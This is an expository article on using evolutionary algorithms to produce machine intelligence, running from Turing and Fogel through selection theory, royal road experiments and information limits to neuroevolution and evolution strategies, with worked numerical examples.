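# Evolving machine intelligence, and the problem of what to select for

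## Evolutionary search and the idea of breeding a machine mind

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modeled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the rest, often repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. Engineers use such algorithms for scheduling, mechanical design and much else. Since Alan Turing, some people have hoped that they could also produce a machine with general intelligence, roughly the ability to do well at many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Natural evolution produced the human brain without a designer, so a computer running a faster version of the same process might produce such a machine. The exact definition of general intelligence is disputed, which matters for this proposal because the algorithm has to score candidates on something.

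### A robot in eight digits

Suppose a small wheeled robot has a light sensor on its left side and another on its right, and each sensor reports only "light" or "dark". The robot is always in one of four situations: dark on both sides, light on the left only, light on the right only, or light on both. It also has four possible actions, numbered in binary: stop (00), turn left (01), turn right (10) and drive forward (11). A controller for this robot is a list of four actions, one per situation, so it can be written in eight binary digits. The string 00 01 10 11 makes the robot stand still in the dark, turn towards light on one side, and drive forward when both sensors detect light.

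The string is the genotype, the encoded description that the algorithm copies and alters. The phenotype is the working system that results, in this case a robot moving about on a floor. All the strings that exist at one time make up the population, and one round of scoring and copying is a generation. If the experimenter wants robots that find a lamp, she writes a fitness function, a rule that gives each candidate a number. That number could be the seconds a robot spends within a metre of the lamp during a two-minute trial. Selection uses these numbers to determine which strings get copied.

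Mutation is a change, usually random, to a copied string. The robot above never moves if it starts with its back to the lamp. Flipping its second digit fixes this by producing 01 01 10 11, which turns left in the dark until a sensor detects the light. Recombination, or crossover, makes a new string from parts of two or more parents. For example, 0101 0000 turns left in the dark but never drives forward, while 0000 1011 drives forward when it faces the lamp but stands still in the dark. Neither will score well. Joining the first half of 0101 0000 to the second half of 0000 1011 gives 0101 1011, the same string that the mutation produced.

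All 256 possible strings can be laid out so that each sits next to the eight that differ from it by a single digit, at a height equal to its fitness. This is a fitness landscape, an idea the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Mutation and recombination produce new strings, and selection moves the population uphill. Evolutionary search is unnecessary with only 256 strings, since two-minute trials of them all would fit into a long day. But a controller of 300 digits has about 10^90 variants, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A search can test only a tiny fraction of those, and its success depends on whether good strings tend to have fairly good neighbours.

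*The Genesys System* describes a program at the University of California, Los Angeles, that evolved controllers for simulated ants. Each ant had to follow a trail of black squares across a white grid, with turns and gaps that grew harder along the way. The first population was generated randomly and had no built-in ability to follow trails. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the ants followed the trail almost perfectly. The task helped because it is easy to grade. An experimenter can count squares and see that an ant that manages three turns is better than one that manages two.

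### Turing's child machine

In a 1948 report, published after his death, Turing wrote that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. One kind was "genetical or evolutionary search", which looks for a combination of genes, using survival value as the criterion.

Two years later, Turing turned the remark into a proposal in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper is best known for its imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation alone. Near the end, Turing asked how anyone might program a machine to play it. He guessed that about 10^9 binary digits of storage would be enough. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty people might finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so he wanted a quicker method.

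Turing suggested programming the mind of a child, which ought to be simpler than an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so one would have to teach a machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. Turing saw this as a kind of evolution in which the structure of the child machine is the hereditary material, changes to that structure are mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" replaces natural selection.

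In this scheme, each machine inherits only its predecessor's structure, not what the predecessor learned at school, so selection acts on the capacity to learn rather than on any particular knowledge. That seems sensible, and the capacity to learn is closer to general intelligence than skill at finding lamps is.

Turing gave two reasons to expect his process to be faster than natural evolution. The first reason is that survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them faster. In the wild, a slight advantage shows up only as slightly more descendants over many generations, whereas an experimenter can give two machines the same lessons and compare them. The second is that the experimenter does not have to wait for random mutations. If he can find the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of the kind of change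 that would fix it.

Both reasons depend heavily on what the experimenter knows. Comparing two machines quickly helps only if the experimenter can tell which is better, and Turing did not say how to score a child machine's progress. Tracing weaknesses requires some understanding of how the machine works, but he conceded a few pages later that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He thought this would apply most strongly to the later education of a machine whose basic design was already well tried, so the experimenter may still be able to diagnose weaknesses early on. This becomes harder as more of the machine's ability comes from training.

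Turing had few experimental results. He taught one simple child machine a few things by reward and punishment, but called his method too unorthodox for the attempt to count as a real success. He also noticed that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. This limit applies well beyond his own machine. A fitness score is limited in much the same way, because it shows that one candidate did better than another but not why.

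### Fogel's predicting machines

*A Quick Presentation of Evolutionary Computation* counts about ten independent efforts to simulate evolution that began from 1953 onwards, in Australia, the United States and Europe. Alex Fraser was evolving binary strings with crossover by 1957, and a year later R. M. Friedberg was trying to get computers to program themselves through mutation. Lawrence Fogel's attempt aimed most directly at intelligence. According to *Lawrence J. Fogel*, a biography on the engineering-history site ETHW, he developed what he called evolutionary programming from 1960, while a senior staff scientist at General Dynamics in San Diego.

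While other researchers of the period were copying the wiring of the brain or the rules of thumb that people use to solve problems, Fogel wanted to copy evolution, the process that had produced brains. This required a view of what intelligence is, which he set out with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh in a 1966 book, *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*. They described intelligent behaviour as the ability to predict one's environment and to turn each prediction into a suitable response, given some objective. Prediction comes first because a creature that cannot anticipate a threat or an opportunity has no basis for choosing a response. In *Toward Autonomous Spacecraft*, Fogel, Calabrese and colleagues (1982) still held that the lack of this ability "generally precludes intelligent behavior", which means that prediction is necessary for intelligence, not that it is sufficient.

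Prediction also has a great practical advantage in that a computer can score it. Fogel reduced the environment to a sequence of symbols and had each candidate predict the next one. His candidates were finite-state machines, which have memory, whereas the eight-digit robot responds only to its current sensor readings. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and a table gives the output symbol and the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. The same input can therefore produce different outputs, depending on the inputs that came before it.

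Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1966) gave a small example in *Adaption of Evolutionary Programming to the Prediction of Solar Flares*, a report for NASA. They ran a parent machine over a short stretch of past symbols, compared each output with the symbol that came next, and counted each miss as an error of 1. The parent's average error was 0.8. An offspring that differed from it in two output symbols had an average error of 0.6 on the same stretch, so it replaced the parent. In general, an offspring could differ in an output symbol, a transition between states, the number of states or the starting state. They also suggested a form of recombination in which several machines vote on each symbol. If three machines are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time.

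The experiments in the book kept three machines at a time. Each produced one mutated offspring, all six took the same test, and the best three survived. On a repeating pattern of twelve binary digits, one run produced perfect predictors after the nineteenth symbol, just over a cycle and a half into the pattern. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel confirmed the result in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*. They repeated the task with 100 machines over 750 generations, and the best machine's average score climbed towards 100 per cent. In some runs Fogel, Owens and Walsh also penalised each machine 0.01 for every state it had. Without such a penalty, a machine can memorise the sequence instead of predicting it, by growing until it is a copy of the sequence.

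The user defined a good prediction with a table of penalties. The table could penalize all mistakes equally, penalize them according to their size, or give extra weight to predicting one particular symbol correctly. Fogel and colleagues made clear that the machines that evolve depend on this table, and that if someone changes it partway through, the surviving machines gradually change too.

An experiment with prime numbers showed how much the results depended on the scoring. The environment was a string that marked each successive whole number with a 1 if it was prime and a 0 if it was not. The evolved machines came to predict the string rather well with very few states. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, however, so a machine can do well without detecting any pattern in them. Only 168 of the first thousand whole numbers are prime, and a machine that always outputs 0 is right 83 per cent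 of the time. The experimenters then changed the scoring so that a correct 1 earned as many points as there had been 0s before it. The machines came to mark multiples of 2 and 3 as not prime, with some sign of the same for multiples of 5. The experimenters had also lengthened the stretch of past symbols on which they tested each machine, but the new scoring was what made always guessing 0 a losing strategy. Selection, mutation and the string of primes were unchanged.

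*Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* reports that the evolutionary process consistently beat human subjects who saw ten symbols and had to name the next. Fogel's son David, also a researcher in the field, put it more cautiously in *Evolving Solutions that are Competitive with Humans*, calling the program "competitive or slightly more capable" than the graduate students it faced. Guessing symbols is a narrow skill, however. In another experiment in the book, the team generated sixteen signals in four families, with similar peaks and valleys within each family, and evolved a machine to predict each signal. Every machine predicted its own signal well. The team hoped that each machine would also predict other signals in the same family better than signals outside it, and so sort the signals into families as a person would at a glance. None did. The book points out, reasonably,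 that nobody had required the machines to see likeness as people do. Still, skill at the scored task did not produce the related skill that the team wanted but had not scored.

### Three other families

*Evolutionary Computing* lists Fogel's method as one of three that people in different places developed during the 1960s. John Holland's genetic algorithms, also American, work on strings much like the robot's and use both crossover and mutation. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel invented evolution strategies, in which a candidate is a list of real numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part. Altenberg (2016) notes in *Evolutionary Computation* that evolution strategies vary these numbers by small random changes drawn from a bell curve. John Koza's genetic programming, which he set out in a 1992 book, evolves computer programs themselves, typically by swapping branches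 between programs.

Much of this work had nothing to do with minds. In the mid-1960s, Schwefel used an evolutionary algorithm to design a nozzle that outperformed the previous human design. Nozzles suit the method because an engineer can directly measure the quality she wants on a test bench.

### Who decides what is fit

The word "fitness" has two different meanings here. In biology it means an organism's success in leaving descendants. *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation* (2011) follows the biologist Ernst Mayr in describing evolution as two steps, random variation and selection. In this account, individuals whose behavior better suits their environment survive and reproduce. Nobody chose leaving descendants as the criterion or keeps score; lineages that leave none die out. Intelligence was never the criterion, although it helped some lineages, and bacteria have done very well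 without it.

David Fogel describes survival as the primary goal of all living things, and defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt its behaviour to meet its goals in a range of environments. On this view, intelligence often belongs to the evolving lineage rather than to any one animal in it. A lineage of frogs, for example, can evolve camouflage that no individual frog invented. This may be a reasonable way to describe animals, but it is less useful to someone who hopes to breed a machine mind. She needs the individual machine to be intelligent, and a lineage can adapt for a billion years without producing an intelligent individual.

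In an evolutionary algorithm, by contrast, somebody has to write the fitness function before the first generation runs, and selection then favours whatever scores well under it, whether or not the author intended that. Turing proposed rewarding the machine that learns best, and Fogel the one that predicts best. Both leave open the hard part, which is deciding what the machine should learn, or which sequences it should predict and how heavily to penalise each mistake. A usable rule would have to be precise enough for a computer to apply, and quick enough to apply to an enormous number of candidates. It would have to detect small differences between very poor machines, because the early generations will contain little else. It would also have to be hard to satisfy without intelligence, unlike the first scoring rule for the primes. Nobody has yet written such a rule for general intelligence.

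## How selection, recombination and mutation change a population

Fogel's experiments kept three machines at a time and changed them by mutation alone. Most later evolutionary algorithms keep hundreds or thousands of candidates and also use recombination, but the loop is much the same everywhere:

1. Make a starting population of genotypes, usually at random.
2. Build the phenotype from each genotype and score it with the fitness function.
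3. Choose parents, giving higher scores a better chance.
4. Recombine some pairs of parents to make children, and copy the other parents as they are.
5. Mutate the children at a low rate.
6. Put the children in place of some or all of the old population and return to step 2. Stop when a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

In most applications, step 2 takes nearly all the computing time, so researchers usually compare search methods by the number of evaluations they need, meaning the number of times the fitness function scores a candidate.

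### One generation by hand

A simple example is a population of four strings, each with six binary digits, where a string's fitness is the number of ones it contains. The best string is 111111, which makes it easy to see what selection, recombination and mutation each contribute.

| String | Fitness | Chance of selection per draw | Expected copies in four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 110100 | 3 | 30% | 1.2 |
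| B 011000 | 2 | 20% | 0.8 |
| C 101101 | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| D 000100 | 1 | 10% | 0.4 |

The population's mean fitness is 2.5. Under the selection rule in the table, each string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. The expected fitness of a parent is 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.0, so selection raises the expected mean by 0.5 without creating any new strings.

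Suppose the four draws produce A, C, B and C. Their mean fitness is 3.25, a little better than expected, and luck matters a good deal in a population this small. Crossing A and C after the second digit produces 111101, with a fitness of 5, and 100100, with a fitness of 2. The first child is fitter than both parents, and the second is less fit than both. Crossover only moved 1s between the strings (there are still seven), so the pair's mean is still 3.5. But the spread is wider, which gives the next round of selection larger differences to act on. B and the second C pass through uncrossed.

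All four of the original strings have a 0 in the fifth place, so crossing them can never put a 1 there, but mutation can. Flipping the fifth digit of 111101 gives 111111, the best possible string. A random flip has a one in six chance of hitting that digit, and otherwise it lowers the string's fitness from 5 to 4. Mutation becomes more likely to do damage as the strings get better. If the fifth digit is flipped, the new generation is 111111, 100100, 011000 and 101101, with a mean fitness of 3.5.

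### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price found a formula for how far one generation changes the average of any trait. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, introduced the approach, and biologists now write the result as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait an individual has, and w is the number of offspring it leaves. A bar means an average over the population, so Δz̄ on the left is the change in the average of z from one generation to the next.

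Cov(w, z) is the covariance between an individual's number of offspring, w, and its trait value, z. It is the average, over all individuals, of w's deviation from its mean multiplied by z's deviation from its mean. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when the two have no linear relationship. Dividing by w̄, the mean of w, puts the covariance on the scale of relative success. The other term, E(w Δz) / w̄, measures change in the trait during transmission from parent to offspring. Δz is the average difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average over all parents. Weighting by w makes parents with many offspring count for more.

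The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any population. To check it on the four strings, let the trait be the number of ones. Under proportional selection, a string's expected number of copies is proportional to its score, so the score can stand in for w. The score is also the number of ones, so the covariance of score and trait is the variance of the scores. The scores lie 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 away from their mean, so their variance is (0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 2.25) / 4 = 1.25. Dividing by the mean of 2.5 gives 0.5, the same rise as before.

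Crossover adds nothing to the transmission term here, because it doesn't change the total number of ones. Mutation's contribution depends on how many ones the parents have. If each digit flips with probability m, the number of ones in a string that starts with k changes by m(6 − 2k) on average. Gains and losses cancel when the parents average three ones. If they average five, and each child has one flip on average, mutation lowers the average by two thirds of a one per generation, and selection has to make up that loss before the population can improve.

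The same calculation works for each digit separately. This time the trait is simply whether a string has a 1 in that place.

| Digit | Strings with a 1 there | Share before selection | Expected share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, C | 50% | 70% |
| Second | A, B | 50% | 50% |
| Third | B, C | 50% | 60% |
| Fourth | A, C, D | 75% | 80% |
| Fifth | none | 0% | 0% |
| Sixth | C | 25% | 40% |

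The changes add up to 0.5, as they should. A 1 in the second place adds as much to the score as a 1 in the first, but selection does not change how common it is, because the two strings with a 1 there have the same average score, 2.5, as the two without. The fifth digit does not change either, because it is the same in all the strings.

Selection therefore changes a trait only to the extent that the trait varies with the score among the current candidates, whether or not it caused the score. If there were a seventh digit that the fitness function ignored, and A and C happened to have a 1 there, the share of 1s at that digit would rise from 50 to 70 per cent, just as it does at the first digit. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Likewise, a breeding programme for machines would raise intelligence only to the extent that the more intelligent candidates got higher scores.

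### Selection pressure and lost diversity

The Price equation shows that proportional selection weakens when scores differ little relative to their average. Adding 100 to every score in the example leaves the strings and their order unchanged, but reduces the expected rise from 0.5 to 1.25 / 102.5, or about 0.012. Selection nearly stops for the same reason late in many searches, when every surviving candidate is fairly good.

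Tournament selection avoids this by using only the order of the scores. The algorithm picks a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent, repeating this for each parent it needs. The number of candidates it picks, called the tournament size, sets the selection pressure, which is how strongly the algorithm favours better candidates. With the four strings, and allowing the same string to be picked more than once, tournaments of two give parents an expected fitness of 3.125, and tournaments of three give 3.44. Adding 100 to every score would not change which string wins a tournament.

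Stronger selection pressure improves the population faster at first, but it also removes the variation that selection needs. In a population of 1,000, a single best string wins every tournament it enters, and with tournaments of twelve it gets about twelve copies in the next generation. If nothing altered the copies, they would make up about four fifths of the population after three generations. With tournaments of two, this would take about eleven generations. Once nearly all the strings are the same, crossing them produces the same string again, and only mutation can produce anything new. If that string is a local optimum, better than all its neighbours but not the best overall, the search is stuck, a problem called premature convergence.

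Very low selection pressure also has drawbacks. Hutter and Legg (2006), in *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, point out that if an algorithm deletes candidates at random to make room for new ones, a rare good candidate may disappear before it has produced an equally good child. Diversity shrinks even without selection, because some candidates leave more copies than others by chance. Without enough mutation, this genetic drift eventually leaves the whole population with one genome.

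The right selection pressure depends on the problem, and usually nobody knows it in advance. Hutter and Legg based fitness uniform selection on the observation that an engineer normally needs only one excellent candidate. The algorithm draws a random number between the lowest and highest scores in the current population, then picks the candidate whose score is nearest. It therefore selects from each fitness level about equally often, however many candidates share that level. In an example from *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection*, a candidate that shares its level with 49 others is twice as likely to become a parent as one that shares its level with 99.

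Fitness uniform selection strongly favours good candidates early on because they are rare, and it doesn't need a setting for selection pressure. Hutter and Legg give the example of a thousand candidates with scores from 50 to 70 and a newcomer with 73. It picks the newcomer about 8 per cent of the time, against 1.2 per cent for tournaments of twelve. As more candidates reach the top scores, the advantage of each one shrinks, and they never take over the population. The drawback is that the algorithm also keeps breeding from poor candidates, which may take up about half its effort.

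Keeping poor candidates can sometimes speed up a search. Hutter and Legg analysed an artificial problem in which each candidate is a point in a square with sides of length 1. A vertical strip and a horizontal strip, each of narrow width Δ, cross the square. A point outside both strips scores 3, a point in only one scores 1 or 2, and a point where they cross scores 4. This fitness function is deceptive, meaning that it leads the search away from the goal because the steps towards it score badly. Ordinary selection discards points in a single strip, so it has to find both strips more or less at once, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials. Fitness uniform selection keeps those points because their scores are rare, so mutation then has to find only the other strip. This takes about 4/Δ to 5/Δ trials. For strips 1 per cent wide, that is 400 to 500 trials instead of roughly 10,000. Their experiments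 confirmed the difference in scaling.

The results were more mixed on standard problems. Hutter and Legg tested the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, using 20 cities with random distances between them and a population of 1,000. Tournaments of three improved too slowly, tournaments of twelve got stuck, and tournaments of six were about right. Without any tuning, fitness uniform selection did at least as well as the best tournament size. On set covering, which asks for the cheapest collection of sets that together cover every item, it matched well-tuned tournaments in populations of 1,000 or more but did worse than them in smaller ones.

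Fitness uniform selection did badly on a logic problem in which 150 true-or-false variables had to satisfy as many as possible of 645 conditions. The population as a whole was diverse, but its few good candidates were much alike, and the search seemed to need variety among the good ones. The scoring scale mattered here too. When Hutter and Legg scored each candidate by one divided by the number of conditions it failed, which widens the gaps between the best scores, fitness uniform selection did about as well as tournaments.

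A related rule they tried seems safer. It leaves selection unchanged and, when a candidate must be removed, deletes one from the most crowded fitness level. On the 20-city and set-covering problems, this beat random deletion at every tournament size and population size they tested. On the logic problem it made little difference, except at low selection pressure, where it was slightly worse. Both rules still distinguish candidates by score, whereas novelty search, a later method, compares what the candidates do.

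### Building blocks and the royal road

In the worked example, crossover produced the best child before mutation, but it also produced a bad one. Recombination is worth using only if it creates good combinations more often than it breaks them up.

Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, had an explanation for why crossover should help. A schema is a pattern such as 11\*\*\*\*\*\*, where an asterisk can be either digit. Every string matches many schemas, so scoring a population also gives rough estimates of the fitness of far more schemas than there are strings. The building-block hypothesis holds that a genetic algorithm works by finding short schemas that raise fitness, then using crossover to join them into longer and better ones. If this is right, crossover can combine half-solutions from two different strings in one child, whereas a search that changes one string at a time would have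 to find both halves itself.

The idea was popular but had little firm theory behind it. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) designed a fitness function to suit it as well as possible. Each string had 64 digits in eight blocks of eight. A block scored 8 points if all its digits were ones and nothing otherwise. Completing two neighbouring blocks that formed a pair added a bonus of 16 points, completing either half of the string added 32, and completing the whole string added 64, for a maximum of 256. Crossover should have been able to progress through these levels quickly.

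At first, crossover seemed to help. With a population of 128, the algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string, compared with 1,022 without crossover. A hill climber, which keeps a single string and tries to improve it, never found the best string in 50 runs of 256,000 evaluations each.

When Mitchell and colleagues then removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, the average search fell from 590 generations to 427. They had expected it to slow down without these intermediate rewards. The bonuses had caused premature convergence. A string with a completed pair scored 32, while a string with one completed block elsewhere scored 8, so descendants of the first string took over in a few generations. They also carried whatever zeros were in its other blocks. This hitchhiking often wiped out blocks that the population had already found in the rest of the string. Intermediate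 rewards can evidently slow a search when each is so large that the first string to earn it displaces all the others.

The success against the hill climber did not last either. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tried three kinds of hill climber on a simpler royal road, which gave 8 points per complete block and no bonuses.

| Method | Average evaluations to find the best string |
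|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | not found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | not found within 256,000 |

The random-mutation hill climber, which won by a factor of ten, is about the simplest search there is. It flips one random digit and keeps the new string if the score is equal or higher. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute its advantage to accepting equal scores. Most flips in an unfinished block do not change the score, so the landscape is mainly flat. The other two hill climbers move only when the score rises, and they restart from a new random string when no single flip improves it. The random-mutation climber keeps accepting flips that leave the score unchanged until it completes a block, and it never accepts a flip that breaks a completed one.

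Mitchell, Holland and Forrest also worked out how fast recombination could be in principle. With only one block to complete, a hill climber making random flips needs about 301 evaluations. With eight blocks, it wastes more and more flips on blocks that are already complete, and the expected total rises to about 6,549, close to the measured 6,179. By their formula, an idealized genetic algorithm needs only about 700. It draws a fresh random string each time, recognizes any complete block in it, and instantly crosses that block into a saved string. A given block turns up in one random string out of 256, and the algorithm can search for all eight in parallel. In general, the idealized algorithm is faster than the hill climber by a factor of roughly the number of blocks.

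The idealized algorithm is given the target blocks in advance. A real one must infer them from the scores of whole strings, and hitchhiking interferes with that inference. To come near the ideal, a real algorithm needs a large population and selection slow enough that no position comes to hold the same digit in nearly every string. Selection must still be strong enough to preserve a good block once one appears, and crossover has to join blocks faster than mutation discovers them. These requirements conflict. For example, frequent mutation maintains variety but also breaks finished blocks.

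A fourth version of the royal road was designed to strike the balance. It had 128 digits in sixteen blocks, and the score rose by only a small step when a string reached a new level: one block, then a matching pair, then a group of four, then a group of eight. The genetic algorithm and the random-mutation hill climber were about equally quick to the first level. The genetic algorithm was much faster to the next two, and reached the group of four about twice as often. Neither reached the group of eight within a million evaluations. So recombination can help in the way Holland proposed, but Mitchell and Forrest conclude that invoking the building-block hypothesis is not enough. Even on a landscape designed for recombination, the benefit depended on the size of the rewards.

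### How much a population can learn per generation

Turing had noticed that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys very little information each time. The physicist David MacKay studied a similar limit for natural selection. He asked how quickly a population can acquire information about which genes are good when the only feedback is survival or death. He published his analysis in 1999 and included it in his 2003 textbook, *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, which has no building blocks, a genome is a string of G binary genes, and its fitness is the number of genes in the good state, as in the four-string example. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

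First suppose there is no recombination. Each individual leaves two copies of itself, and each of the G genes in a copy flips with probability m. These mutations make the children's fitness vary, and culling the worse half then raises the average by about √(mG) genes per generation. But once more than half of the genes are good, mutation turns more good genes bad than bad genes good. If f is the fraction of good genes, the average loss is 2mG(f − ½). A higher mutation rate therefore increases both the gain and the loss. At the best rate, the net gain is about 1 / (8(f − ½)), which is half a gene per generation when three quarters of the genes are good, regardless of the genome's length.

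Suppose instead that the survivors pair up and each couple has four children, who inherit each gene from either parent at random. Two parents usually have different sets of good genes, so some children get more than either parent and others fewer. Recombination provides this variation without breaking any genes. The gain is about 0.62 × √(f(1 − f)G) per generation, which, unlike the gain without recombination, grows with the length of the genome. With 1,000 genes, three quarters of them good, it is about 8.5 genes per generation, seventeen times the gain without recombination. By these formulas, a population that starts with half its genes good reaches a perfect genome in about 80 generations with recombination and about 1,000 without it. MacKay also found that a recombining population can tolerate a far higher mutation rate, of the order of 1/√G per gene instead of 1/G.

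In terms of the Price equation, selection uses up variance in fitness, and something has to replace it. Without recombination, the only source of new variance is mutation, which does more harm as the population improves.

Other authors have put the limit much lower. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 result that a species typically gains a small fraction of a bit per generation in the part of the phenotype under selection, even with sexual reproduction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a limit of one bit per generation for mammals and also says that sex makes no difference. The rate in MacKay's model exceeds both limits. A population that goes from half its genes being good to all of them being good acquires G bits, so each additional good gene is worth two bits on average.

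*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) largely explains the disagreement. It measures information by how far selection shifts the probable outcomes of evolution away from what chance alone would produce. It proves a general ceiling on the information gained per generation, equal to the population size multiplied by the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. The ceiling doubles if selection acts on both parents of each child. Culling exactly half the population gives a cost of selection of one bit, so the ceiling for 1,000 individuals without recombination is 1,000 bits rather than one.

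Populations may fall far short of that ceiling. Hledík and colleagues found that very strong selection on a single gene gains only about one bit per unit of cost, while weak selection can gain up to as many bits as there are individuals. The stricter limits came from models that left out chance, and so did not account for the low cost of shifting many genes slightly. In one simulation with 1,000 genes and only 40 individuals, selection barely shifted any single gene, yet together the genes held 88 bits. In another, with 10,000 genes, populations without recombination maintained less information at any given cost.

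MacKay's result still rests on favourable assumptions. Each gene contributes to fitness independently, so a good gene helps whatever the other genes are. If genes work only in particular combinations, mixing two good parents can easily produce bad children. MacKay also counts time in generations, which is natural in biology, where a whole generation lives at once. For an evolutionary algorithm, the amount of computation depends on the number of evaluations. A recombining population of 1,000 has 2,000 children to score in each generation, so 80 generations require 160,000 evaluations. Random-mutation hill climbing needs about 6,800 on the same 1,000-gene problem, but it has to make them one after another, while a large enough computer can score a whole generation at the same time.

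## What can be evolved: weights, networks, learning rules and programs

The genotype limits what evolution can find, whatever the fitness function. A robot with an eight-digit genotype could not evolve to remember where it last saw the lamp, because its genotype cannot encode the internal states that Fogel's machines had.

The encoding also determines which designs are a small mutation apart. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so raising a setting from 7 to 8 takes four flips at once, and a population can stay at 7 even if 8 scores better. Evolution strategies avoid this problem because they work on real numbers. A more expressive genotype can describe more good designs, but good designs usually make up a smaller share of all the designs it can describe.

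Much of the work on evolving intelligence uses neural networks and is called neuroevolution. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends some function of the total to other units. An experimenter can fix the layout and evolve only the weights, evolve the layout too, or evolve the network's learning rule. Lately many experimenters have started from a network that someone else has already trained.

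### The weights of a fixed network

With a fixed layout, the genotype is a list of d weights, written θ, and the fitness function gives it a score f(θ). The gradient g lists how fast the score rises as each weight increases, and a small step along it raises the score more than a step of the same size in any other direction. Backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, computes the gradient by working backwards through the network with the chain rule of calculus. It works only if the score changes smoothly with the weights.

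An evolution strategy estimates the gradient from scores alone. It makes N copies of the network and adds noise σε to the weights of each, where ε is a list of d independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the change. The estimate is

ĝ = (1 / Nσ) × Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where the sum runs over the N copies. To see why this works, suppose σ is so small that the score changes almost in a straight line:

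f(θ + σε) ≈ f(θ) + σ(g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_d ε_d)

We can multiply both sides by the noise in a single weight, ε₁, and average over many copies. The f(θ) term averages to zero because the noise is positive as often as negative. The products of noise in two different weights also average to zero. Only σg₁ε₁² is left, and ε₁² averages 1, so dividing by σ gives g₁. The same calculation works for every other weight.

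For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its score is 3a + b, so the gradient is (3, 1). With σ = 0.1 and the noise vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), used instead of random ones to keep the arithmetic short, the four copies' scores differ from the parent's by 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Multiplying each difference by the first value in its noise vector and averaging gives (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.3. Doing the same with the second value gives (0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.1. Dividing both averages by σ gives the gradient, (3, 1), using only the noise and the scores.

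When σ is larger, the estimate targets the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average score of all the copies around θ, as Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) derive in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. Smoothing helps with a score such as the number of correct answers, which changes in whole steps and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. In practice, researchers often subtract the population's mean score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation, so the network moves towards copies with above-average scores and away from those below average. *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes the copies as particles around the network, which moves towards their reward-weighted centre of mass.

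The drawback is that the estimate needs many evaluations. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) analyses a close relative of it that tries each perturbation both forwards and backwards. With N perturbations and d weights, the mean squared error is about (d − 1) / N times the squared length of the gradient. A network with a million weights therefore needs about a million perturbations before the error shrinks to the size of the gradient itself. A bigger network also takes longer to run, so the computation needed for an equally accurate step grows with the square of the number of weights. Backpropagation gets all d components of the gradient with roughly the computation of two extra runs of the network.

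In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a crude estimate could be good enough to train networks to play Atari video games from the screen, with one network per game. Reinforcement learning, the usual method, has a network act by trial and error and then typically uses backpropagation to make well-rewarded actions more likely. After an hour on 720 processor cores, the evolution strategy did better on 23 games and worse on 28 than A3C, a reinforcement-learning method that had trained for a day. The evolution strategy used three to ten times as much play. The work spreads easily over many processors because they need to exchange only scores, since each can regenerate the others' noise from a shared random seed.

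The same year, Such and colleagues at Uber trained networks without estimating a gradient at all. Their *Deep Neuroevolution* used a genetic algorithm without crossover on networks of more than four million weights. The best 20 of 1,000 networks became parents, and each child was a copy of one parent with random noise added to its weights. The results on 13 Atari games were competitive with A3C and the evolution strategy. On some games, picking the best of many random networks beat at least one of the established methods, so a high score on those games evidently did not require much search.

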